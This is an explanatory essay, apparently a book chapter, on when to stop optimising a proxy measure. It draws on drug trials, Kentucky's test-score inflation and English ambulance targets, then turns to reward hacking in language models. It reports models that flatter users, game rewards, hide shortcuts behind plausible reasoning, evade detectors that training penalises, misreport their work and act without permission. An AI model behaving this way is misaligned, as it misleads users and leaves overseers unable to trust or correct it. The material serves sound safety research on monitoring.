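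A stopping rule therefore needs prompt and complete data as well as a threshold. It also needs time, and how much depends heavily on the size of the harm. If two groups are equal in size and one dies at h times the rate of the other, a trial has roughly an even chance of reaching P = 0.01 after (5.15/log h)² deaths. That is about 30 deaths for a harm as large as CAST's, 130 for ILLUMINATE's and 670 for ACCORD's. ACCORD's committee stopped the intensive treatment after only 460 deaths, with a P value of 0.04, when a strict boundary would have kept patients on it longer. The committee had watched the trend for several months and judged that the likely harm outweighed any benefit.

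The excess deaths by then were 34 in CAST, 31 in ILLUMINATE and 54 in ACCORD. Torcetrapib was not yet on sale, so nearly all its harm occurred in trials. Doctors were already prescribing the CAST drugs, which at the trial's death rates would have caused about 46 extra deaths per 1,000 similar patients in ten months. Testing a treatment before people use it widely can save more lives than detecting harm a few months sooner.

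Many treatments approved on a surrogate never get such a test. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease on the basis of a surrogate, for example because it shrinks tumours, if the company agrees to confirm the benefit later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed up 46 such approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases. They also examined 48 approvals that the agency had made permanent. It based that decision on survival in 19 cases and on a surrogate again in nearly all the rest.

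### Campbell's law and Kentucky's test scores

In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, set out what people now call Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's remark about statistical regularities because it predicts damage to the activity as well as to the measure.

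Campbell admitted his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

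Kentucky provided better evidence. In the early 1990s the state introduced new tests, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and promised money to schools whose results improved. Scores rose in every subject. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that a spokeswoman for the state education department was "real happy with the gains over the last five years".

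In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated whether pupils had learned as much as their score gains suggested. Among other comparisons, they checked these gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and has no consequences for their schools. Researchers call a low-stakes test used for this purpose an *audit test*. If a gain on the main test reflects real learning, much of it should appear on the audit test too. The part of a gain that does not reflect learning is called *score inflation*.

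Between 1992 and 1996, the average mathematics score of Kentucky's fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on KIRIS and by less than 0.2 on NAEP. A gain of 0.6 would lift an average pupil above 73 per cent of the original group, and a gain of 0.2 above 58 per cent. Among eighth-graders, the gain on KIRIS was about four times the gain on NAEP. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS in two years but did not improve on NAEP.

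Teachers had a similar impression. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that they credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

This is strong evidence that the scores exaggerated what pupils had learned, but it does not show that Kentucky had passed a turning point. NAEP mathematics scores rose, and reading scores did not clearly fall. No one can attribute the mathematics gain to KIRIS, because every public school in the state took part and scores were also rising elsewhere in the country. If Kentucky had first offered the rewards to a random half of its schools and given the audit test in both halves, it could have found out whether the programme helped pupils, hurt them or made no difference.

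### When the second test covers different things

A defender of KIRIS could reply that the two tests do not cover the same material. Kentucky's teachers were supposed to teach what the state had decided to test, and pupils may have learned a lot that NAEP does not test.

This reply can plausibly explain a small gap between state test and NAEP results, but not a large one. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 70 per cent of the state test covers material that is also on NAEP, and that pupils improved on that part by 0.17 standard deviations. For their overall state test scores to rise by 0.6, they would have to improve by about 1.6 standard deviations on the remaining 30 per cent, which is hard to believe. But if state test scores rose by 0.03 while NAEP scores fell by 0.02, a gain of about 0.15 on the remaining material would explain the difference, and a gain of that size is quite possible.

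CRESST (2003), an American research centre on educational testing, therefore considers the simple comparison useful only when the two trends are very far apart. It recommends finding out which skills improved and by how much, then asking whether those are the skills people mean when they say pupils are better at mathematics. Knowing what teachers concentrated on also helps, so CRESST tried out survey questions that asked them. If pupils improve at solving equations only when the questions look like last year's, the gain is probably inflation, however much material the two tests share.

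Recent gaps are much smaller than Kentucky's. Using data from 2009 to 2024, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimated in *Two Watches* that state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They did not estimate how much of this difference is inflation and how much is a better match between the state test and what schools teach.

The audit test also has errors. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, so its estimate of a two-year change is off by about 0.047 standard deviations, nearly as much as the average gap it would need to detect. The gap is clear when averaged over hundreds of comparisons, but two years of NAEP results could not show it in a single state. Over eight years, a gap that kept growing at the same rate would reach 0.2 standard deviations, while NAEP's error would stay about the same because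 it depends on only two samples. But the state would have to keep its own test unchanged throughout, and only 64 per cent of the state results that Reardon and colleagues examined were comparable from one NAEP test to the next. If changes of test were independent of one another, about one series in six would stay comparable through four such intervals.

People also disagree about what causes score inflation. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, examined an earlier scandal over American test scores and blamed cheating and lax security instead of high stakes. An audit test can show that a gain is inflated, but not which explanation is right. The cause matters when deciding whether to stop, because better security might fix cheating without removing the rewards.

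### Who could act on the second measure

In the drug trials, the people who saw the data on deaths had no stake in the treatment, looked at the results regularly and had the authority to recommend stopping. CAST's board told the trial's sponsor of its decision the same day, and the doctors running the trial learned of it the next day. Nobody in Kentucky had a comparable job. The federal government ran NAEP, the state ran KIRIS, and outside researchers compared them when they had the data and the funding. Their main report came out six years after the first KIRIS results. Earlier that year, according to Education Week (1998), another report had advised the state's lawmakers to change the system before paying schools any more rewards, which would have meant a wait of at least two years.

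The harm was also easier to count in medicine. In Kentucky, it consisted of lessons spent on test preparation, money paid to the wrong schools, and five years in which officials overestimated how well their reform was working. No one has a figure for how much the pupils would otherwise have learned.

The largest difference is that almost everybody agrees that fewer deaths are better, though even in medicine this agreement has limits. NIH's *ACCORD Clinical Trial Publishes Results* (2008) notes that intensive control of blood sugar had reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves in other trials. In ACCORD, it caused about one extra death for every 95 patients over three and a half years. A patient who fears blindness more than a small increase in the risk of death might still have wanted similar treatment, and the trial's results could not show that this preference was mistaken.

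NAEP is another test of reading, mathematics and a few other subjects. A school may also want its pupils to be curious, kind or able to judge an argument. A reform could raise scores on both tests while making pupils worse in all these respects. Random assignment would not reveal this harm, because researchers would have no agreed way to decide which group of pupils had turned out better.

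## Warning signs when the true objective cannot be measured

A company that trains a language model to be helpful may be unable to measure its true objective, just as a school may be unable to measure its pupils' curiosity. EvalStop needs an evaluation score that follows the true objective, and SimHack forecasts only hacking that hidden tests can detect. Without such measures, people have to look for indirect signs that a proxy has stopped working. Each sign is a reason to investigate, and works better for some of the four mechanisms of failure than for others.

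### Proxies that begin to disagree

A school might drill its pupils for one exam and also give them an exam from a different board. If marks on both rise at first, but later rise only on the exam they were drilled for, the school can tell that at least one of the exams no longer measures what it used to, even without knowing how much its pupils understand.

English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the hospitals' records with a survey of patients. In 2004–05 the official figure was 96 per cent within four hours, but only 77 per cent of the patients surveyed reported waits that short. The gap suggests that the official figure was too high, or that patients remembered their waits as longer than they were. It does not show that waits had got worse, because the survey figure had also risen,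 from 69 per cent two years earlier.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how disagreement among reward models changes under optimisation. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained each one five times on the same preference data, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The researchers also trained a language model against one of the reward models to summarise Reddit posts. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

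Comparing reward models' rankings is safer than comparing their scores. Reward models trained on pairs of answers learn only which answer to a question is better and by how much, so two models can give the same answers very different scores and still rank them identically.

Disagreement among proxies cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose a worthless answer deserves a score of 0, and five reward models give it 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The standard deviation of the scores is only 0.16, yet every score is too high by about 3. Averaging the scores does not help, because it reduces only the error that differs between models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the shared error from the error that differs between models, and concludes that disagreement cannot reveal the shared part.

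Eisenstein and colleagues found five errors of this kind by examining the output of language models trained against the average of five reward models. About half of an assistant's answers had become lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts had doubled in length and copied more of the original. Models trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Training against just one of the five reward models mostly produced the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation had moved the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

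The proxies therefore need to differ in more than their random seeds. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that ensemble members often come from one base model and may develop correlated errors. Using different data can also help. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged their results with a large model that had not seen the preference data, they found more reward hacking than with a judge trained on the same preferences.

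### Distance from the conditions in which the proxy worked

Suppose a school compared exam marks with interviews and found that they agreed well among pupils given up to ten lessons of drilling. That comparison is weak evidence about pupils given forty, and the school can notice this just by counting lessons. This kind of signal is well suited to detecting extremal failures.

KL divergence is an average, so it can hide a large change in a single habit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that adopts a flattering tone with little effect on its overall divergence. Similarly, if the share of answers written as lists rose from 8 to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the KL divergence would be about 0.61 nats, slightly less than for best-of-4. Counting lists would reveal the change immediately, but someone would first have to think of doing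 so.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether distance from a trusted program could be used to detect harmful programs that controlled simulated traffic or set restrictions during a simulated epidemic. For each task, they chose a trusted program with acceptable results, then measured distance as how differently other programs would act in the same situations. Of the 74 programs to classify, 38 were harmful.

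The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it would rate a random harmful program as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Across five tasks and three ways of measuring distance, scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every measure fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one measure scored 45 per cent and another 88. Neither score is precise, because that task had only 13 programs and each score is based on 42 pairs. But a team choosing a measure beforehand would have had little to guide it.

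Distance is also an ambiguous warning sign because optimisation is supposed to change behaviour. The trusted programs were only moderately good, so a better program would also have had to behave differently from them.

### Sudden jumps

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings (traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game) and trained neural networks of various sizes on them. With five of the proxies, larger networks achieved a lower true reward, and with four of those five the fall was abrupt.

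In one case, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose sharply because the motorway was clear, but average journey time also rose because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

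Anyone watching the proxy would have seen the jump, but could not have predicted it from the earlier trend. The correlation between proxy and true reward would not have been a reliable warning either, because in most cases it was still positive after training, including some in which the true reward had fallen.

These jumps occurred between networks of different sizes, so a team following a single training run might never see one. The team could look for them by comparing each new model's behaviour with that of the smaller model before it. This comparison reveals the damage only after it has happened, so it is most useful to a team that can go back to the earlier version.

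A sudden jump can be a real improvement, as when a pupil finally grasps fractions. Harm can also occur without a jump, as it did in the blood sugar simulation, though whether that case was harmful depends on whose objective counts. The larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues counted them as worse because they used more insulin than a poorer patient might want to pay for.

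### Bunching just inside a target

In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The government published a rating for each service, and managers of failing services could lose their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it four years later.

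Response times vary for many reasons, so the number of calls at each response time should decline unevenly past eight minutes, with no sudden break there. Inspectors found breaks in about a third of services. Some charts had a tall spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly suggested that staff had changed slightly late times to meet the target.

To test for this, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls answered at each time between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, extended it over the next minute, and compared the forecast with the records. Suppose the forecast is 60 calls between 8:01 and 9:00, but the records contain only 25. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 45. If the service had 1,000 such calls, recording the missing 35 as within eight minutes would raise the share that met the target by 3.5 percentage points. The number of altered calls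 is probably smaller than 35, because they end up in the minute used to fit the line and make the forecast too high.

The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic alterations had improved reported performance by at most 6 per cent. Reported performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the target brought substantial improvement. The warning sign was genuine, but stopping the whole programme because of it might have been a mistake.

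Bunching also has innocent causes. One service had spikes at every whole minute because its staff rounded the recorded times. A deadline can also make people hurry. Waiting times in hospital emergency departments peaked at the four-hour limit, and some hospitals had called in extra staff to meet it.

The more serious weakness is that people can manipulate a target without leaving a spike. Ambulance services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classed this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further, hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them there.

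Bevan and Hood list four situations in which records show that a service has met its target. All may be well, other work may have suffered, the service may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or somebody may have falsified the data. Bunching helps to identify only the last, which belongs to the adversarial mechanism. Bunching also requires a threshold, so it cannot occur with a proxy that rewards every extra point equally.

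Control-room staff at the Wiltshire ambulance service were still changing response times up to three years after inspectors had named the service as one of the worst offenders. Between April 2005 and July 2006, they altered nearly 600 response times for life-threatening calls.

### Reading the highest-scoring cases

Some failures are obvious to anyone who watches the system for a few seconds. In a video game studied by Pan and colleagues, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some networks achieved excellent scores by exploiting a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game continued.

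Reading the highest-scoring cases makes sense because optimisation favours whatever scores well. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers use a shortcut, and all of these are in the top 5 per cent by proxy score. A reader would need to read 299 random answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the shortcut, but only 14 random answers from the top group, where one in five uses it.

In experiments with biased AI judges, Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the point at which the biased judge's scores had diverged from an unbiased judge's and the shortcut had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Five of the researchers then read answers from around those dates in a blinded check of whether the shortcut was visible. Outside an experiment there is no unbiased judge, but anyone can read the highest-scoring answers. They should do so repeatedly during training, because in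 the experiments shortcuts in tone and wording tended to appear early and self-praise later.

Reading individual outputs can in principle catch any of the four mechanisms, provided the damage is visible in the output itself. Some problems are visible only across many outputs. For example, one answer written as a list looks reasonable, but half of all answers being lists is a problem. A reader should therefore compare a batch of top answers with a batch from before optimisation. Even then, readers may miss problems because they like the same features that the proxy rewards, and they cannot see effects that come later or fall on other people.

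### Using language models as readers

People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers increasingly ask other language models to look for reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They combined eleven public datasets and drew 5,021 cases, some honest and some containing hacks, from six of them. Six language models each saw the task and the response, including any tool use, and estimated the probability of reward hacking.

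The table shows five of the detectors. The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, was unavailable for some of the cases with tools.

| Detector | AUROC | Honest cases flagged | Accuracy, long tool-use cases | Accuracy, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
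| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

None of these was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so better detectors are probably possible. The share of hacks that the four best caught fell by 25 to 28 percentage points on the two datasets in which a model uses tools over many turns. Those datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and kinds of hack, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the drop to tool use alone.

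A team choosing when to stop wants to notice hacking while it is still rare. Suppose the team uses the Gemini model to screen 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. If none are hacks, the model will flag about 22. If 1 per cent are hacks and the model catches 89 per cent of them, which is roughly what its accuracy implies, it will flag about 31. Chance could easily produce a difference that small between two checkpoints, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers would not be hacks. If 5 per cent are hacks, the model will flag about 65, a change that would be hard to miss.

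This calculation assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful when the answers are changing. Quan and colleagues trained a small detector on some of the datasets and tested it on one they had left out. Training raised its AUROC on five of the six datasets but lowered it by 0.14 on the other, so training on familiar hacks can make a detector worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

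Results also depend on what the detector is given. When Qwen 3.5 Flash was given only the written reasoning, its AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.645 on a sample of 800. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that take a shortcut while writing plausible reasoning that conceals it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it and can better control what it shows.

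### Signals inside the model

If a model's words may be misleading, a monitor can instead use its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces each word. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained simple classifiers to tell the two copies' activations apart. The monitor estimates the probability of hacking at every word and averages these estimates over the response.

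The researchers tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent hacking examples. They compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. F1 ranged from 0.76, for the Llama model trained with 5 per cent hacking examples, to 1.00. The other two models scored about 0.9 with the 5 per cent mixture. That mixture is probably the closest to the start of a problem, when a team would most want a reliable alarm.

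Signs of hacking often appeared before the model gave its final answer. In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning would suit Llama but might miss hacking in Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues treated GPT-4o's judgements as correct, so their comparison cannot show that the monitor finds hacks GPT-4o would overlook. They also used only one dataset of hacking examples.

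*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for warning signs early in a training run, rather than early in a single answer. It probes a model's activations for the ability to tell which answers are correct, which ones the proxy will accept, and how to exploit the difference. This ability developed before sustained hacking and helped to forecast it while visible hacking was still rare. But the ability persisted under rewards that suppressed open hacking, so a team that stopped whenever the probe detected it might stop a run in which the model could exploit a loophole but wasn't doing so.

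### Why a settled result is not reassuring

Results can stop changing and still be wrong, though people often take stability as a good sign. Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, studied such a case with a system that searches medical abstracts to decide whether a treatment works. Journals publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, so a longer search finds more papers that favour the treatment, whether or not it works.

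Suppose a treatment has no effect, but 60 per cent of the published papers report a benefit. If a system goes by the majority, its chance of wrongly concluding that the treatment works is about 68 per cent after five papers, 82 per cent after 20 and 98 per cent after 100. As papers accumulate, the share reporting a benefit settles near 60 per cent, and the conclusion becomes very stable but is almost always wrong.

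Sun and Guo tested their system on 140 questions already answered by Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. The treatment helped in half of them and had no effect in the other half. With a limit of three search steps, the system reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 7.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 15.7 per cent with a limit of 20. On questions where the treatment had no effect, accuracy fell from 47 per cent to 40 per cent when the limit was raised.

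They then stopped each search once the system's beliefs had almost ceased to change between steps. Sun and Guo point out that this test cannot show whether the system has settled on the right answer or a wrong one. Yet it reduced the share of lost answers to 7.1 per cent and raised overall accuracy from 61 to 69 per cent. It probably worked because it stopped the search after an average of 4.3 steps instead of 11.4, when fewer biased papers had accumulated. When the system reached the right answer, it usually did so at the first step. Even with this rule, the system misjudged 40 per cent of the treatments that had no effect.

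A team training a model can make the same mistake. If its proxies agree and its detectors raise no alarm, there may be nothing wrong, or the proxies and detectors may share an error that now affects every answer. Stable results alone do not make the first explanation more likely.

### What happens when silence earns a reward

A team with a good detector will be tempted to use it in training. Suppose an honest answer scores 70 points and a dishonest one 90, and the team deducts 40 points whenever the detector raises an alarm. A dishonest answer that triggers the alarm now scores 50, less than an honest one, but a dishonest answer that goes undetected still scores 90. Training strengthens whatever scores highest, so if undetected dishonest answers occur at all, they are likely to become more common. The alarms stop whether the model has become honest or has learned to evade the detector, so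 the team cannot tell from their absence which has happened.

How much training degrades a warning signal depends on how directly it acts on that signal. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), monitors stopped flagging any known hacks when training penalised their readings directly, but still flagged nearly all of them when the readings only adjusted the reward. Using a detector only to decide when to stop puts less optimisation pressure on it than either method, at least until repeated redesigns build that pressure up again.

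The other signals also become less reliable once a model or an organisation has a reason to avoid triggering them. If a team deducts points for disagreement among reward models, training will favour answers that all the reward models overrate. An ambulance service that knows inspectors look for spikes can reclassify late calls instead. A national audit in 2006 found that some services had changed the urgency of calls after the event.

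### The signals side by side

The mechanisms in the table are those each signal is best placed to catch.

| Signal | What people observe | Mechanism caught | Main source of false alarms | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among proxies | Rankings or trends diverge as optimisation continues | Regressional and causal; extremal if the proxies extrapolate differently | Unusual options that are actually good | Errors that all the proxies share |
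| Distance from validated conditions | Outputs or behaviour unlike those on which people tested the proxy | Extremal | Real improvement, which also changes behaviour | Harmful changes that are small or that nobody measures |
| Sudden jumps | An abrupt change in score or behaviour | Extremal and adversarial | Real breakthroughs | Gradual decline |
| Bunching | Too many results just inside a target and too few just outside | Adversarial | Rounding, or honest effort to meet a deadline | Changed definitions, and proxies with no threshold |
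| Reading top-scoring cases | Shortcuts or odd habits that are common among the best scores | Any that leaves visible traces | Unfamiliar but sound solutions | Faults that readers like or cannot see |
| Language models as detectors | A rising share of flagged answers | Extremal and adversarial | Honest answers that resemble hacks, especially while hacking is rare | Long tool-use records and new kinds of hack |
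| Activation monitoring | Internal patterns that resemble those seen in known hacking | Extremal and adversarial | A model that recognises a loophole but does not use it | Hacks unlike the training examples |
| A settled result | Scores or conclusions stop changing | None by itself | A temporary plateau | A stable wrong answer |

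## Deciding whether to stop when the signals disagree

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

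OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. That test was closer to a fresh sample of the proxy than to a separate check on it, because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things, and the company had just trained the model on such feedback. If users like flattery, both the training and the test will favour a model that flatters them.

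OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between their impression and the good results, and it released the update because the users in the test had liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

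### Undetected, or detected and overruled?

OpenAI said its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily.

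On either account, somebody noticed that something was wrong and the company overruled them. But nobody had measured how sycophantic the model was, so the company had to weigh an impression against numbers. OpenAI could have measured this, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against release was qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. That may catch problems the A/B test missed, because volunteers probably resemble the vocal users who complained about the April update immediately. However, the promise doesn't specify how strong testers' doubts must be to outweigh good results. That threshold depends on how harmful it would be to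 block a good release or ship a bad one.

### How likely must harm be?

Suppose one more step of optimisation gains 1 if the turning point is still ahead and loses 5 if it has passed. If p is the probability that it has passed, the step gains (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p on average, so the team should continue only while p is below 1/6. With a gain of g and a loss of L, the limit is g/(g + L).

Now suppose p is 10 per cent, and the team has an alarm that sounds in 80 per cent of runs that have passed the turning point and in 20 per cent of runs that have not. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 have passed it, and the alarm sounds in 80 of those and in 180 of the other 900. If the alarm sounds, the probability that the run has passed the turning point rises to 80 in 260, or about 31 per cent, and the team should stop, even though most alarms are false. If the alarm doesn't sound, the probability falls to 20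 in 740, or about 3 per cent, and the team should continue. The team gains 0.62 per step on average by following the alarm, compared with 0.40 by always continuing.

The same alarm would be useless to a team that started with p below about 5 per cent, because the team should carry on even if the alarm went off. A team that started with p above about 44 per cent should stop even if the alarm stayed silent.

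A team can also pause to investigate. If investigating lowers the gain by 0.3 and settles the question, it is better than continuing when p is above 6 per cent, and better than stopping for good when p is below 70 per cent. In the example, the team should continue if there is no alarm and investigate if there is one, which raises the average gain to 0.72 per step.

### When the loss cannot be undone

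A team that can restore a saved copy of its model may lose only some computing time by going too far. If that loss is 0.5 instead of 5, the limit on p rises to two thirds, and a single alarm is not enough reason to stop. If the loss is permanent and equal to 100, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. Another step would then be unjustified even if the alarm had not gone off, because p would still be 3 per cent. To justify one, the team would need an alarm that caught at least 93 per cent of the runs that had gone too far, with the same rate of false alarms.

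Releasing a chatbot is only partly reversible, because a company can restore the old software but cannot undo what the new version did to people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, but the cases suggest how serious the harm from such a product can be.

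### Why two alarms may count as one

Suppose the team has two alarms, each as accurate as the one in the example, and the initial probability of having passed the turning point is 10 per cent. The table shows how that probability changes depending on whether the alarms share causes.

| Relation between the alarms | Both sound | Both silent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 0.7% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 40% | 1.8% |
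| The second always copies the first | 31% | 2.7% |

Two reward models trained on the same preferences may be close to the bottom row. Whether the alarms are independent matters most when a loss would be permanent. With a limit of 1 per cent, silence from two alarms would justify another step if they were independent, but not if they copied each other half the time.

If two alarms are equally accurate and only one sounds, they cancel out and the probability of a problem stays at 10 per cent. If one is more accurate than the other, counting the signals on each side can mislead. OpenAI had good results from its standard tests and its A/B test, but its testers had doubts. The standard tests did not measure sycophancy, so their good results were hardly evidence against it. The A/B result may even have been evidence of a problem. If a flattering model wins such a test nine times in ten and a sound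 one six times in ten, a win raises the probability of a problem from 10 per cent to 14. Doubts from testers as accurate as the alarm in the example would then raise it to 40 per cent.

OpenAI does not give the real figures. If its testers think that most new models feel slightly off, their doubts about this one meant little, and the decision to release it was more reasonable than it now looks. A company can find out how much its testers' doubts mean by recording their verdict on every release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

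### What to settle before the run

The person who holds the checking measure should have no stake in a good reading, like a clinical trial's monitoring committee. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company, Beta Corp., that scored its workers with a system called TechMetric. Workers secretly gamed their scores, managers praised them when the scores rose, and some managers told low scorers to get advice from the colleagues who gamed the system most. The managers also wanted high scores, so they had little reason to question them. By the time of the April update, the rate at which users came back had become an important measure for OpenAI's ChatGPT team.

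The team should also use its estimates of gain and loss to decide which reading triggers a stop. It can set a trigger for human judgement as well as for scores. For example, six testers could each record a verdict before seeing the A/B results, with two objections enough to delay the release until somebody has investigated. If they gave their verdicts afterwards, a good result might persuade them to ignore their doubts. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends fixing a date for a routine review of any metric and listing the events that would bring the review forward.

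Somebody needs the power to override the rule, because missing data, for example, can cause a false alarm. But overriding it makes sense only if that person knows something that the alarm does not reflect. In the worked example, the probability that the alarm is genuine would have to fall from 31 per cent to below 1/6, which takes evidence more than 2.2 times as likely if the alarm is false as if it is genuine. A good A/B test result would not qualify, since a model that flatters users would get one too. Requiring the person to write down the evidence would make a weak reason easier to spot.

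In September 2026 OpenAI again had conflicting results and decided to stop. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the new model was less lazy than before, but it was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. The company cancelled the release planned for October, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This time the faults had shown up in tests, which probably made them harder to dismiss than an impression that something felt off.

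Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. OpenAI's position supports that argument, because the company earns money from releases and can overrule its own safety staff, as it did with its testers in 2025. An outside body would have less to gain from a release, but it would need full access to the tests and the expertise to interpret them.

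Finally, the team should decide how it will choose a version to restore. A fault may have been growing for several versions before people notice it, so the team should keep more than one old version and run any new test on each before choosing. In April 2025 OpenAI restored its chatbot's late-March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

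### After the stop

If an investigation shows that the alarm was false, the team can resume where it left off. It should still record the false alarm, because it needs these records to estimate how accurate the alarm is.

A team can repair a proxy that works well up to a point. OpenAI's training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. User feedback was still useful, because a thumbs down usually means something has gone wrong, so reducing its weight made more sense than discarding it. The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

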